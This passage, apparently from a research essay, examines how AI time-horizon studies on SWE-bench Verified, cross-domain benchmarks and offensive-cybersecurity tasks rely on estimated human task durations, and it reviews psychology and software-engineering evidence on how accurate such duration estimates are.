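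AI models' results could be used to check the estimated lengths without anyone having to finish those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fit a model that gives each of the 228 tasks a difficulty, based on its human time and on which AIs solved it. They use the same curve for tasks with measured and estimated lengths. Letting the curve differ between the two groups could show whether tasks estimated at eight hours are easier for AIs than tasks measured at eight hours. If they are, the estimates are probably too long compared with the measured times.

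Such a check could not correct the estimated length of any single task, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AIs. Even the average difference would need care, because tasks that no baseliner completed may contain an obscure trick or a confusing instruction that also makes AIs fail, and this would make the estimates look too short. Tasks that METR never gave to anyone would be less affected, so it would help to know which estimated tasks those are.

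## SWE-bench Verified and other horizon studies built on estimated durations

METR timed people on most of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Several other horizon studies, including one of METR's own, use benchmarks where most of the durations are estimates. The best documented of these benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. It became a standard test of AI coding.

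### How SWE-bench Verified got its time labels

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, filed about a public Python project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI receives the issue and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests that it cannot see. People had already solved all of these issues, but GitHub doesn't record how many hours they worked, so OpenAI asked other developers to estimate the time.

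According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 issues, with three developers looking at each one. Their main job was to find unclear issues and unfair tests. Near the end of the questionnaire, which is public as OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they also estimated how long an experienced engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the code would take to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write it.

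The annotators chose between four time ranges. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) counted the issues in each range and the lines of code that the original solutions changed. The shares of all 1,699 issues in each range come from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which presents a companion benchmark of visual software problems.

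| Estimated time | OpenAI's example | Share of the 1,699 issues | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 24.5% | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 53.3% | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | An esoteric issue that needs a lot of research | 2.8% | 3 issues | – |

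OpenAI kept as many of the long issues as it could, but few passed the quality checks. About 377 of the 1,699 issues were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 of those (12%) made it into SWE-bench Verified. Roughly 37% of the shorter issues passed the checks.

According to *SWE-smith* (2025), which reuses the labels, each label is the range that most of the three annotators chose, or the middle range if all three differed. OpenAI's announcement does not give a rate of agreement. The closest available figure is for SWE-bench Multimodal, where three annotators sorted 100 issues into the same four ranges with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that annotators achieved. Given how common each range was, two annotators choosing at random would have agreed about 35% of the time, so this kappa means that two annotators agreed about 86%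 of the time.

Annotators can agree with each other and still all be wrong. OpenAI's annotators studied the original solution before estimating the time, and it is easy to underestimate how long a five-line fix takes to find once you have seen it. Brand and Denain point out that the estimates correlate well with the amount of code changed. This is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the annotators could see how much code had changed and OpenAI's example for the longest range mentions changes of more than 100 lines.

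### A doubling time of 70 days

Kwa and colleagues needed a single length for each issue to fit time horizons, so they used the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. This gives 30 minutes for the second range and two hours for the third. For the longest range, they chose an upper end of 16 hours, which gives eight hours. They used 3.9 minutes for the shortest range, which implies a lower end of one minute. A lower end of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes, and this choice affects 39% of the issues.

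They then fitted horizons to the published results of six models in the usual way. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The horizon of OpenAI's o1 was six times as long as that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks and 62 times as long on SWE-bench Verified.

Part of that 62-fold increase is an extrapolation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, although no issue is estimated to take less than 3.9 minutes. The 50-second figure reflects how often the model failed on the easiest issues and how steep the fitted curve is.

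Kwa and colleagues suggest that the labels understate the time for easy issues more than for hard ones. This would make the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerate the growth from those models to stronger ones. As a check, they had contractors solve six issues. The four labeled under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The two labeled one to four hours each took between two and three hours, with an average of 132 minutes. The estimate ratio is therefore 0.12 for the easy issues and 0.91 for the harder ones.

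Errors of this size would more than account for the faster trend. The estimates rise from 3.9 minutes for the easy issues to 120 minutes for the harder ones, which is almost five doublings, or 346 days at 70 days each. The contractors' times rise from 33 minutes to 132 minutes, which is only two doublings. If the models took the same 346 days to get from the easy issues to the harder ones, their horizon in contractors' time doubled every 173 days, compared with METR's 143.

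The last column of this table applies the same correction to each model, replacing METR's lengths with contractors' times. It interpolates linearly on a logarithmic scale between the two ranges that METR checked and extends the same line beyond them.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | On SWE-bench Verified, from the labels | On SWE-bench Verified, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
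| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

With the adjustment, five of the six models have horizons 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as on METR's tasks, and GPT-4o's is 4.3 times as long. The ratio no longer changes steadily from weaker to stronger models, as it would if progress on SWE-bench Verified had really been faster. The horizons may still be at least twice as long because the four easy issues METR picked were unusually slow to fix, or because these popular projects suit AI models.

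This is a good fit, but six issues are too few to establish it. Brand and Denain make the same objection, and add that METR does not say how well the contractors knew the projects. If times are lognormal, the four timings of easy issues give a 95% confidence interval of 6 minutes to 3 hours for the typical easy issue. METR's estimate of 3.9 minutes is almost certainly too short for contractors. The annotators' "under 15 minutes" could still be right, in which case much of the error comes from where METR placed the issues within that range. The doubling time would be 78 days if easy issues take 6 minutes, 110 days if they take 15, and 143 days if they take about 25.

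### Contractors, maintainers and the time to learn the code

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on four issues from METR's own repository and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The ratio was lowest for the longest issue, which took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the team could accept it. The other three issues took a maintainer 5 minutes each. This pattern suggests why the labels might be most wrong for easy issues.

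The gap is nearly constant in minutes, with the contractors taking between 64 and 93 minutes longer. The extra time looks like a fixed amount needed to find one's way around unfamiliar code, whether the fix itself takes five minutes or two hours. The SWE-bench Verified issues fit the same pattern with a smaller fixed amount. Adding half an hour to METR's lengths gives 34 minutes for the easy issues, where contractors took 33, and two and a half hours for the harder ones, where they took a little over two.

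OpenAI deliberately excluded the time it takes to become familiar with the code by asking about an engineer who has already spent a few hours with it. The labels could therefore be accurate for that engineer but far too short for a contractor who is new to the code. METR's own task lengths come from people without that preparation, so comparing the two doubling times means comparing different kinds of worker.

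A fairly small experiment could separate these possibilities. To find the typical time for easy issues to within a factor of 1.5, METR would need to time about 27 of them once each, which would take some 20 to 30 hours of work. If it timed a larger group and gave half of them a few hours with the code first, it could see whether the annotators had misjudged the work or had only been estimating times for people who already knew the code. Timing issues in the range from 15 minutes to an hour would be even more informative, because they make up half the benchmark and METR timed none of them. Contractors would take about 75 minutes on these issues according to the interpolation in the table, or about an hour if each issue carries a fixed half-hour overhead. If they took 30 minutes, as the labels imply, the explanation would need rethinking.

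### Other reasons for the fast trend

The software that lets a model read and edit code also affects its score. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of an easier version of the benchmark, depending on which software it used. METR used published results, so newer models may have done better partly because people had built better software for them.

Models may also have seen the issues in training. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark for this reason, and explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. If the later 2024 models had seen more of the issues than the earlier ones, this would also shorten the measured doubling time, and correcting the duration labels would not remove the effect.

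Faulty tests have the opposite effect on strong models. A horizon study that counts failures caused by these tests will underestimate how long an issue the best models can handle. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that demand details the issue never mentions, so that a correct solution can fail. It flags 13% of issues estimated at under 15 minutes, 25% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% of those above an hour. Among unflagged issues, the average success rate of 30 leading systems falls from 93% for the shortest to 68% for the longest. Over all issues, it falls from about 86% to 38%. About half of the apparent effect of task length therefore comes from longer issues having more bad tests.

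### METR's study of other domains

In July 2025, METR asked whether horizons grow at similar rates outside its own software tasks. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Thomas Kwa gathered public scores on existing benchmarks and found or estimated a human time for their tasks. The quality of those times varies a great deal:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the human times come from |
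|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | Public records of task attempts |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | Lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Lengths of demonstrations |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Kwa's own times on a sample of problems |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations |
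| SWE-bench Verified | GitHub issues | OpenAI's annotations |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Times that similar puzzles had roughly taken Kwa |
| Mock AIME | Mathematics exam | The exam's 180 minutes, divided by assumption |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Driving | Distances at assumed speeds |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Three of these sources depend heavily on Kwa. For MATH, Kwa attempted problems until there were four examples at each of five difficulty levels, and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa remembered taking about 8 minutes on an easy puzzle, 20 on a medium one and 40 on a hard one while preparing for job interviews. The Mock AIME times also draw on Kwa's experience of taking the exam. If Kwa is faster than METR's baseliners, the horizons on MATH and LiveCodeBench will both be too short, so their agreement is weaker evidence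 than it seems.

Where it had human success rates, METR also divided the time by the share of people who succeed. This gives the total time people would spend if one after another tried until someone solved the task. OSWorld's users succeeded 72% of the time, so its lengths went up by 38%. The effect on Mock AIME is far larger. METR assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes against 5, and that a strong student has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. After the division, the last question has a length of about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam. The guessed success rates widen the range of lengths from 5-fold to almost 50-fold.

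METR did not make this correction for its own tasks, and acknowledges that the omission may make horizons on them shorter than in the other domains.

METR's assumptions about uncertainty cover only some of the possible errors. For LiveCodeBench, it spreads each difficulty level between half and twice the remembered time, so medium puzzles are assumed to take 10 to 40 minutes. This allows for differences between puzzles, but an error in the 20-minute figure would shift the whole range. The range would also be too narrow to cover errors in the estimates themselves, because with the roughly fourfold scatter in METR's later comparison, only about half of the estimates would be within a factor of two.

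AI success rates provide one indirect check on the guessed durations. They fall much faster from easy to hard puzzles on LiveCodeBench than they do with length on METR's tasks. The two declines would match only if hard puzzles took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the guessed five times. Kwa finds that unlikely and suspects hard puzzles are difficult for reasons other than length. METR dropped benchmarks from its main analysis if success barely depended on the assigned time. Video-MME was one of these, since a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily take an hour to answer.

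METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Errors in the durations could easily explain a fourfold difference between these benchmarks, so their order means little. Horizons for using computers through a screen or browser grew about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter. Bad estimates are less likely to explain that gap, particularly because the computer-use durations come largely from recordings. METR warns that the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths.

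*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer version of the desktop benchmark, found a looser link between human time and difficulty for AI agents. Two annotators per task estimated how long a skilled user would take. Of the tasks rated hard for humans, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of those rated easy. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the demands of seeing and operating a screen, which can cause an AI to fail a task that takes a person very little time. Errors in the estimated times would also weaken the link. Timing more people on the "easy" tasks that agents fail would show how much those errors contribute.

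### Estimated durations in cybersecurity

The first cybersecurity horizons show how much the choice of reference person can matter. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks with estimated task times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons doubled about every five months.

Many of the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to find hidden text by breaking into a system. For one benchmark, Cybench, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each task, and these times were his main guide for estimating how long other tasks would take. A commenter objected that these were the fastest times of any team, whereas a horizon should be based on the time of a typical expert. Peters agreed, and thought this could be a significant reason why the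 horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

In a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) described the original estimates as relying heavily on AI assistance. Peters planned to pay a security expert for estimates, reconcile them with first-solve times where those existed, and add two benchmarks based on real software vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study in 2026 that covers both of those benchmarks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the study also includes a new set of 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. The best models had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months if the fit includes only models released since 2024.

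Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours is a 32-fold increase in under a year. Doubling every 5.7 months would produce only about a threefold increase over eight to ten months, although the newest models were above that trend. Most of the remaining increase presumably comes from differences between the studies. Lyptus used different tasks and better estimates, and it may have let the models work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the budget behind the three-hour figure as two million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anyone who combined the two studies into one trend would mistake these differences for progress in AI.

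The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed experts on more of its tasks. In its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, over a third of the task lengths come from timed experts and the rest from expert estimates, which AISI says could be too high or too low. In February 2026, AISI estimated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

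AISI tested this result by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It calculated uncertainty bands by resampling tasks and runs, but neither check varies the task lengths. The longest horizons depend on six tasks of eight hours or more, for which AISI has only a few human timings. The longest task takes an estimated 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use the suite to find where that model begins to fail.

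Neither AISI nor Clark's account of the Lyptus study gives a ratio between estimated and actual times for tasks that experts both estimated and completed. Without any new timings, AISI could test whether the estimates affect its trend by fitting its timed and estimated tasks separately. If the timed third of the suite also gave a doubling time near 4.7 months, errors in the expert estimates would be unlikely to explain the fast trend, at least up to the task lengths where AISI has enough timings.

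## Psychology experiments on predicting completion times

Horizon researchers have rarely published experts' estimates next to measured times for the same tasks, but psychologists have made such comparisons for decades. Their best-known finding is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People who commit it believe their own project will go as planned, even though they know most similar projects ran late. *Backward planning*, a paper on making predictions more realistic, also treats this knowledge as part of the fallacy, so someone who underestimates a task because they have never seen anything like it is making a different mistake.

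METR's estimators predict how long somebody else will take, so they can't commit the planning fallacy in this strict sense. The experiments are still relevant because they show what people base their predictions on, and whether this makes the predictions too short or too long.

### Judging a task by its details or by similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information people can use to predict how long a task will take. As Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) explain in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, singular information is about the task itself, and distributional information is about how long similar tasks took. A student predicting when they will finish a thesis can list the remaining chapters and imagine writing each one, or ask how long last year's students took from the same point. Many researchers call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside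 view.

*Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, describes how to take the outside view. The forecaster collects a sample of similar projects, works out the distribution of their durations or costs, and compares the new project with that distribution.

Buehler and colleagues suggest several reasons why people seldom do this unprompted. Making a prediction directs their attention to the future. Their past tasks may seem too different from one another to form a class. They also tend to blame past delays on circumstances that they don't expect to recur, such as a visit from the in-laws, so they see no reason to allow for a delay this time.

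### The thesis study and its sequels

In their first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student to predict the submission date as accurately as possible, and to give best-case and worst-case dates. The students took 55.5 days on average to submit.

| Prediction | Average | Share of the actual average | Students who finished in time |
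|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 61% | 30% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 49% | 11% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 88% | 49% |

Even the worst-case predictions were slightly too short on average, and about half the students missed them. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real gap was larger. Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

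The second study found the same optimism about ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. The researchers told some students beforehand that the predictions would be checked. This made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to make a good impression. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. On average, 74% of their remarks were about the future, mostly their plans, and only 7% were about past experiences.

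In a fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tried to get students to base their predictions on past experience. All the students had to complete a computer assignment within one or two weeks. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which barely changed their predictions. Another group also described how they could end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time. Their bias disappeared. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, whereas a control group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8.

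But the predictions did not become more accurate. The average error, regardless of direction, was 1.9 days in the group without bias and 1.8 days in the control group. Thinking about the past had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of the students who were still too optimistic. The exercise removed the bias across the group, but it would not have helped an estimator who wants to know the length of one particular task.

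### Finishing dates and working hours

The computer assignment took only about an hour. A student who expected to finish in five days and finished in seven could have known exactly how much work it involved and misjudged only when they would do it. The thesis students were also predicting dates, and illness, other courses or a slow supervisor could have delayed them without adding any work.

A task length in a horizon dataset measures working time, and METR starts the clock when the baseliner starts work. The 61% figure for the thesis students is therefore a poor guide to how far off METR's estimates might be.

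Studies of working time have more mixed results. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book that reviews research from psychology and engineering, reports no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. People's predictions for laboratory tasks, which are usually short and hold few surprises, are about right on average. In the studies that report accuracy, the typical error is 20 to 30%.

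METR's estimates are much noisier, with about half off by more than a factor of two. One likely reason is that most people in these studies predicted familiar work they would do themselves. They could draw on experience, and some could work faster or cut corners to meet their prediction. METR's estimators have no influence on how fast a contractor works, and many of the tasks are unlike anything people have done before. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen find large errors mainly where people have little experience.

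Unbiased predictions can also lead to overruns through selection. People are more likely to start a project if they think it will be quick, so the projects they carry out include a disproportionate number that they underestimated. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Selection has the opposite effect when researchers need long tasks for a benchmark. If they keep tasks because they look like 20 hours of work, they will include a disproportionate number that they overestimated.

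### Forgetting the past or misremembering it

The usual explanation of the planning fallacy is that people know how long similar tasks took but don't use that knowledge. In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed instead that people do use their memories, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, estimates that take the outside view from memory will also be too short.

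The two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If people are too optimistic because they ignore the past, they should be at least as optimistic about a task they have never done. If they are too optimistic because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were, the underestimation should disappear when they have nothing to remember.

Experiments with working time support the memory explanation. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which pianists predicted how long it would take to play pieces from their own sheet music. Their predictions were 48% too high for recently learned pieces, 11% too high for well-learned pieces and 19% too low for extremely well-learned ones. In another experiment, students folded one, three or nine paper rabbits and then predicted how long three more would take. Those who had folded one rabbit predicted too much time, those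 who had folded three predicted too little, and those who had folded nine were even more optimistic. In both experiments, predictions became more optimistic with experience but also more accurate overall.

Correcting people's memories also helps. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), students about to count paper or write an essay first learned how long a similar task had actually taken them. In a third experiment, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned the average time that others had needed. Predictions were more accurate in all three experiments. The students in the 1994 study, who had only their own recollections, did not become more accurate.

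Other evidence is hard to explain by memory alone. The students with the computer assignment remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline, but they finished this assignment several days before it. Predictions based on those memories would have been too pessimistic, yet the students' predictions were too optimistic. Wishes can also affect predictions. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) mentions a study of tax returns in which people expecting a refund predicted earlier filing dates than others did, but filed no earlier.

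Both explanations may be right about different kinds of prediction. The evidence that people ignore past experience comes mostly from predictions of finishing dates, which depend on plans, deadlines and other commitments. The evidence that people remember tasks as shorter than they were comes mostly from tasks that take a few minutes of continuous work. These are closer to what METR's estimators predict, though much shorter.

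A researcher who estimates the length of a benchmark task by comparing it with similar tasks that baseliners completed is using recorded times, the kind of information that improved accuracy in the 2008 study. A task author who remembers that their own solution took "about three hours" has no recorded time, and the true figure may well be higher. METR's estimators have the fewest recorded times for the longest tasks.

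### Are long tasks underestimated more than short ones?

In 1868, the physiologist Karl von Vierordt found that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) tested whether this pattern applies to tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when they predicted the time and when they remembered it.

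The boundary is not always two minutes. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for what felt like the same time. When the circle appeared for between 494 and 847 milliseconds, they held the key too briefly for the 847-millisecond interval. A week later, when the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, they held it too long for that same interval. Their judgements moved towards the middle of the range they had become used to.

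Someone who has spent a week estimating half-hour tasks might therefore see an eight-hour task as long and underestimate it, while someone who usually plans month-long projects might see it as short and overestimate it.

#### How sorting the tasks can create the pattern

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen doubt that all of this pattern is real, because the way researchers sort tasks by size can create it. Suppose several equally skilled people do the same job, and we predict 100 hours for each. One is lucky and takes 80 hours, and another is unlucky and takes 130. If we sort by actual time, the same job appears once as a small job that we overestimated and once as a large job that we underestimated.

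Sorting by *predicted* time produces the opposite illusion, that people overestimate large jobs and underestimate small ones. If a job always takes exactly 100 hours, a prediction of 130 hours is an overestimate and gets sorted with the large jobs, while a prediction of 80 hours is an underestimate and gets sorted with the small ones.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 published studies. All seven that measured task size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more. The studies that measured size by predicted time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks.

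METR's figures give an idea of how large the illusion could be in a horizon dataset. Suppose that the estimates are unbiased at every true length, with METR's noise of 1.05 on the log scale, and that single baseliners vary by 0.78. Let the true lengths have a log standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example. For tasks that appear to be ten times as long as the median task, the typical estimate ratio would be:

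| How we sort the tasks | Typical estimate ratio |
|---|---|
| By the time of one baseliner | 0.61 |
| By the geometric mean of four baseliners | 0.86 |
| By the estimate | 2.1 |

The same unbiased estimates can therefore look 39% too short or more than twice as long as they should be, depending on how we sort the tasks. If two people have completed each task, METR could avoid this problem by sorting the tasks by one person's time and dividing the estimate by the other's. Luck in the first person's time would then not affect the ratio. This would work only for tasks well below the eight-hour limit, because the limit cuts off both people's slow times.

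#### What remains when the experimenter sets the size

Psychologists can also avoid the problem by setting the size of the task themselves. In one experiment, people predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper, with size measured by the number of sheets. They were more optimistic about larger stacks. Other controlled experiments have found the same, so at least some of the pattern is real for small tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that nobody knows how much of it applies to large projects. Software projects of more than 100 hours have a median overrun of about 20%, but the people who plan them are also more likely to forget parts of the work.

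The pattern can result from sound judgement. When people are very unsure how long a task takes, they make smaller errors on average if they move their prediction towards the typical length of such tasks. This makes them overestimate the shortest tasks and underestimate the longest. The careful expert in the earlier example makes this kind of adjustment when lowering a first impression of 30 hours to 15.

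In METR's small check of SWE-bench Verified, three of the four easy issues took contractors longer than the 15 minutes that the label allowed, while both harder issues fell within their range. If a pull towards the middle were the main source of error in AI benchmarks, estimates for easy tasks would be too long, not too short. Something else must have outweighed any such pull, perhaps the fact that the annotators had seen the solutions.

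### Predicting someone else's time

In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when students in the control group would finish the computer assignment. These observers knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some also read what the student had been thinking while predicting, some read how close to deadlines the student usually finished, and some read both.

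The students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days on average but took 6.8, an underestimate of 1.3 days. The observers predicted 8.5 days, an overestimate of 1.7. Observers mentioned what might go wrong more often than the students did (43% versus 10%). Observers who received information about the student's past usually used it.

The observers in this study had an average error of 2.7 days, compared with the students' 1.8, although the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, the essay *Planning Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, says that experienced outsiders are often "much more accurate" than the people who plan and carry out a project.

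The observers were too pessimistic partly because they relied on the students' record. The students had reported usually finishing about a day before deadlines, and this time they finished earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues point out that observers would be too optimistic about someone who finished later than usual. Their study therefore suggests that outsiders give more weight to the record, but it does not establish that they overestimate in general.

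#### Outsiders and working time

When people predict working time instead of dates, the difference between observers and those doing the task mostly disappears. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones reviewed five earlier studies. Two were about finishing dates, often in relation to a deadline, and found that observers were less optimistic than the people doing the task. The other three, which the review classes as predictions of time needed, found no difference in bias. In one of these, people who predicted how long they would take to build a computer stand were as biased as people who predicted how long an average person would take.

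Roy and colleagues then ran their own experiment with pairs of students. A coin toss decided which student would do the task while the other watched from across the table. The task was either to count out 250 sheets of paper or to find the spelling errors in a one-page story. Both students estimated how long the task would take or how long it had taken, depending on the condition.

Counting the paper took a median of 6.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 5. The spelling task took 3.8 minutes, and the median estimate was 4.1. Both those who did the task and those who watched tended to underestimate the counting and overestimate the spelling. If people underestimated their own time because they hoped to finish quickly, the observers should have been less biased. The error seems to come from the task instead, so it would affect an estimator at METR as much as the person doing the work.

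Outsiders can be even more optimistic than the people doing the task. In a study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, teams of two or four people built a Lego model and predicted the total working time of all members. The four-person teams predicted 30 minutes and took 53. On average, they overran their own predictions by 75% and those of students from another university by 140%. These outsiders had thought about the benefits of working together but overlooked the time needed for coordination. Outsiders may also overlook parts of a benchmark task, such as installing the right software or working out what the instructions mean.

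#### Experts predicting beginners

Knowing a task well can distort estimates of how long it takes, as can knowing too little about it. In a study Pamela Hinds published in 1999, people who knew a task predicted how long a beginner would need for it. The tasks were using a mobile phone and building something with Lego. Roy and colleagues report that participants underestimated the beginners' times and remembered their own first attempts as shorter than they had been.

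According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the most experienced people were even more optimistic about how long voicemail operations would take than the beginners who had to carry them out. Hinds called this problem the curse of expertise. People with intermediate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they remembered better how hard the operations had been to learn.

The memory explanation accounts for this well. An expert who has done something a hundred times remembers mostly the fast, recent attempts. The confusion of the first attempt, which is what takes a beginner so long, has faded. As the pianists learned a piece, their predictions changed in the same direction, from too long to too short.

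### What a task author knows

If we simply asked whether people overestimate or underestimate other people's time, these studies would give opposite answers. The observers in 1994 predicted too much time and Hinds's experts predicted too little. Their situations were also very different, and a task author's situation is closer to that of the experts:

| | Observers in 1994 | Hinds's experts | Author of a benchmark task |
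|---|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Date of completion | Working time | Working time |
| Whose time they predict | A student with a deadline | A beginner | A professional who is new to the task |
| What they know | The deadline and often the student's record | How to do the task | The solution and where the difficulties are |
| Typical error | Too long | Too short | Not measured |

An author who estimates from their own knowledge of the solution will therefore probably underestimate the task's length. They know which file contains the bug and which approaches fail, so they may leave out the hours a baseliner spends finding this out.

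The comparison with Hinds isn't exact, because METR's baseliners are experienced professionals and a task author's advantage over them in general skill should be small. But the author may also know the project better. If that gap were as large as the one between METR's maintainers and its contractors, an author who overlooked it would estimate a length at least five times too low. Most authors presumably allow for some of the gap. HCAST's payment terms could have pushed the hours reported for its tasks upward.

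Some people estimate the length of tasks they did not write. A METR researcher who reads only the instructions and looks up the measured times of similar tasks is more like the observers in 1994, and their error will depend on those times. If the eight-hour limit has made the measured times too short, the estimates will be too short as well. A researcher who has no similar tasks to look up is more like the pianists with a new piece or the students who had folded only one rabbit, both of whom overestimated the time they would need. OpenAI's annotators studied fixes that other people had written, so they knew some of what an author would know.

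Hinds's results suggest that the best estimator may be someone who recently solved the task once but didn't design it. Such a person knows how to do the task and still remembers what was confusing. METR's quality-assurance testers are often in this position, and if they record their hours as they work, they don't have to recall how long the task took.

The laboratory tasks took minutes, so they indicate the likely direction of an author's error on a 20-hour task but not its size. METR could learn more by asking each new task's author, and a colleague who has seen only the instructions, to estimate how long the task would take. Nobody has to finish a task to compare the two estimates, so METR could do this for the longest tasks too. If authors' estimates were typically half as long as their colleagues', task lengths would depend heavily on whom METR had asked. METR could then time people on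 some of the shorter tasks to find out which group's estimates were more accurate.

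## Professional developers' estimates of software work

The psychology experiments mostly used tasks of a few minutes, whereas software developers regularly estimate work that takes hours, weeks or years. Researchers in effort estimation have compared many of those estimates with the time the work took. Magne Jørgensen and colleagues at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway did much of this research. Software projects usually take longer than estimated, but the best recent data on tasks of about two hours show little or no underestimation.

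### Whole projects

Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys from six Western countries. They concluded that 60 to 80% of projects finish late or over budget and that the average overrun in cost or effort is 30 to 40%, which is an estimate ratio of 0.71 to 0.77. Moløkken-Østvold, Jørgensen and colleagues, in *A survey on software estimation in the Norwegian industry*, interviewed managers about 52 projects and found a similar average of 41%. The surveys in this table carry the names of their first authors, or of the company that ran them:

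| Survey | Overrun | Estimate ratio | Projects over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, 1984 | 34% (median) | 0.75 | 61% |
| Phan, 1988 | 33% (mean) | 0.75 | – |
| Heemstra, 1989 | – | – | 70% |
| Lederer, 1991 | – | – | 63% |
| Bergeron, 1992 | 33% (mean) | 0.75 | – |
| Standish Group, 1994 | 89% (mean) | 0.53 | 84% |
| Norwegian survey | 41% (mean) | 0.71 | – |

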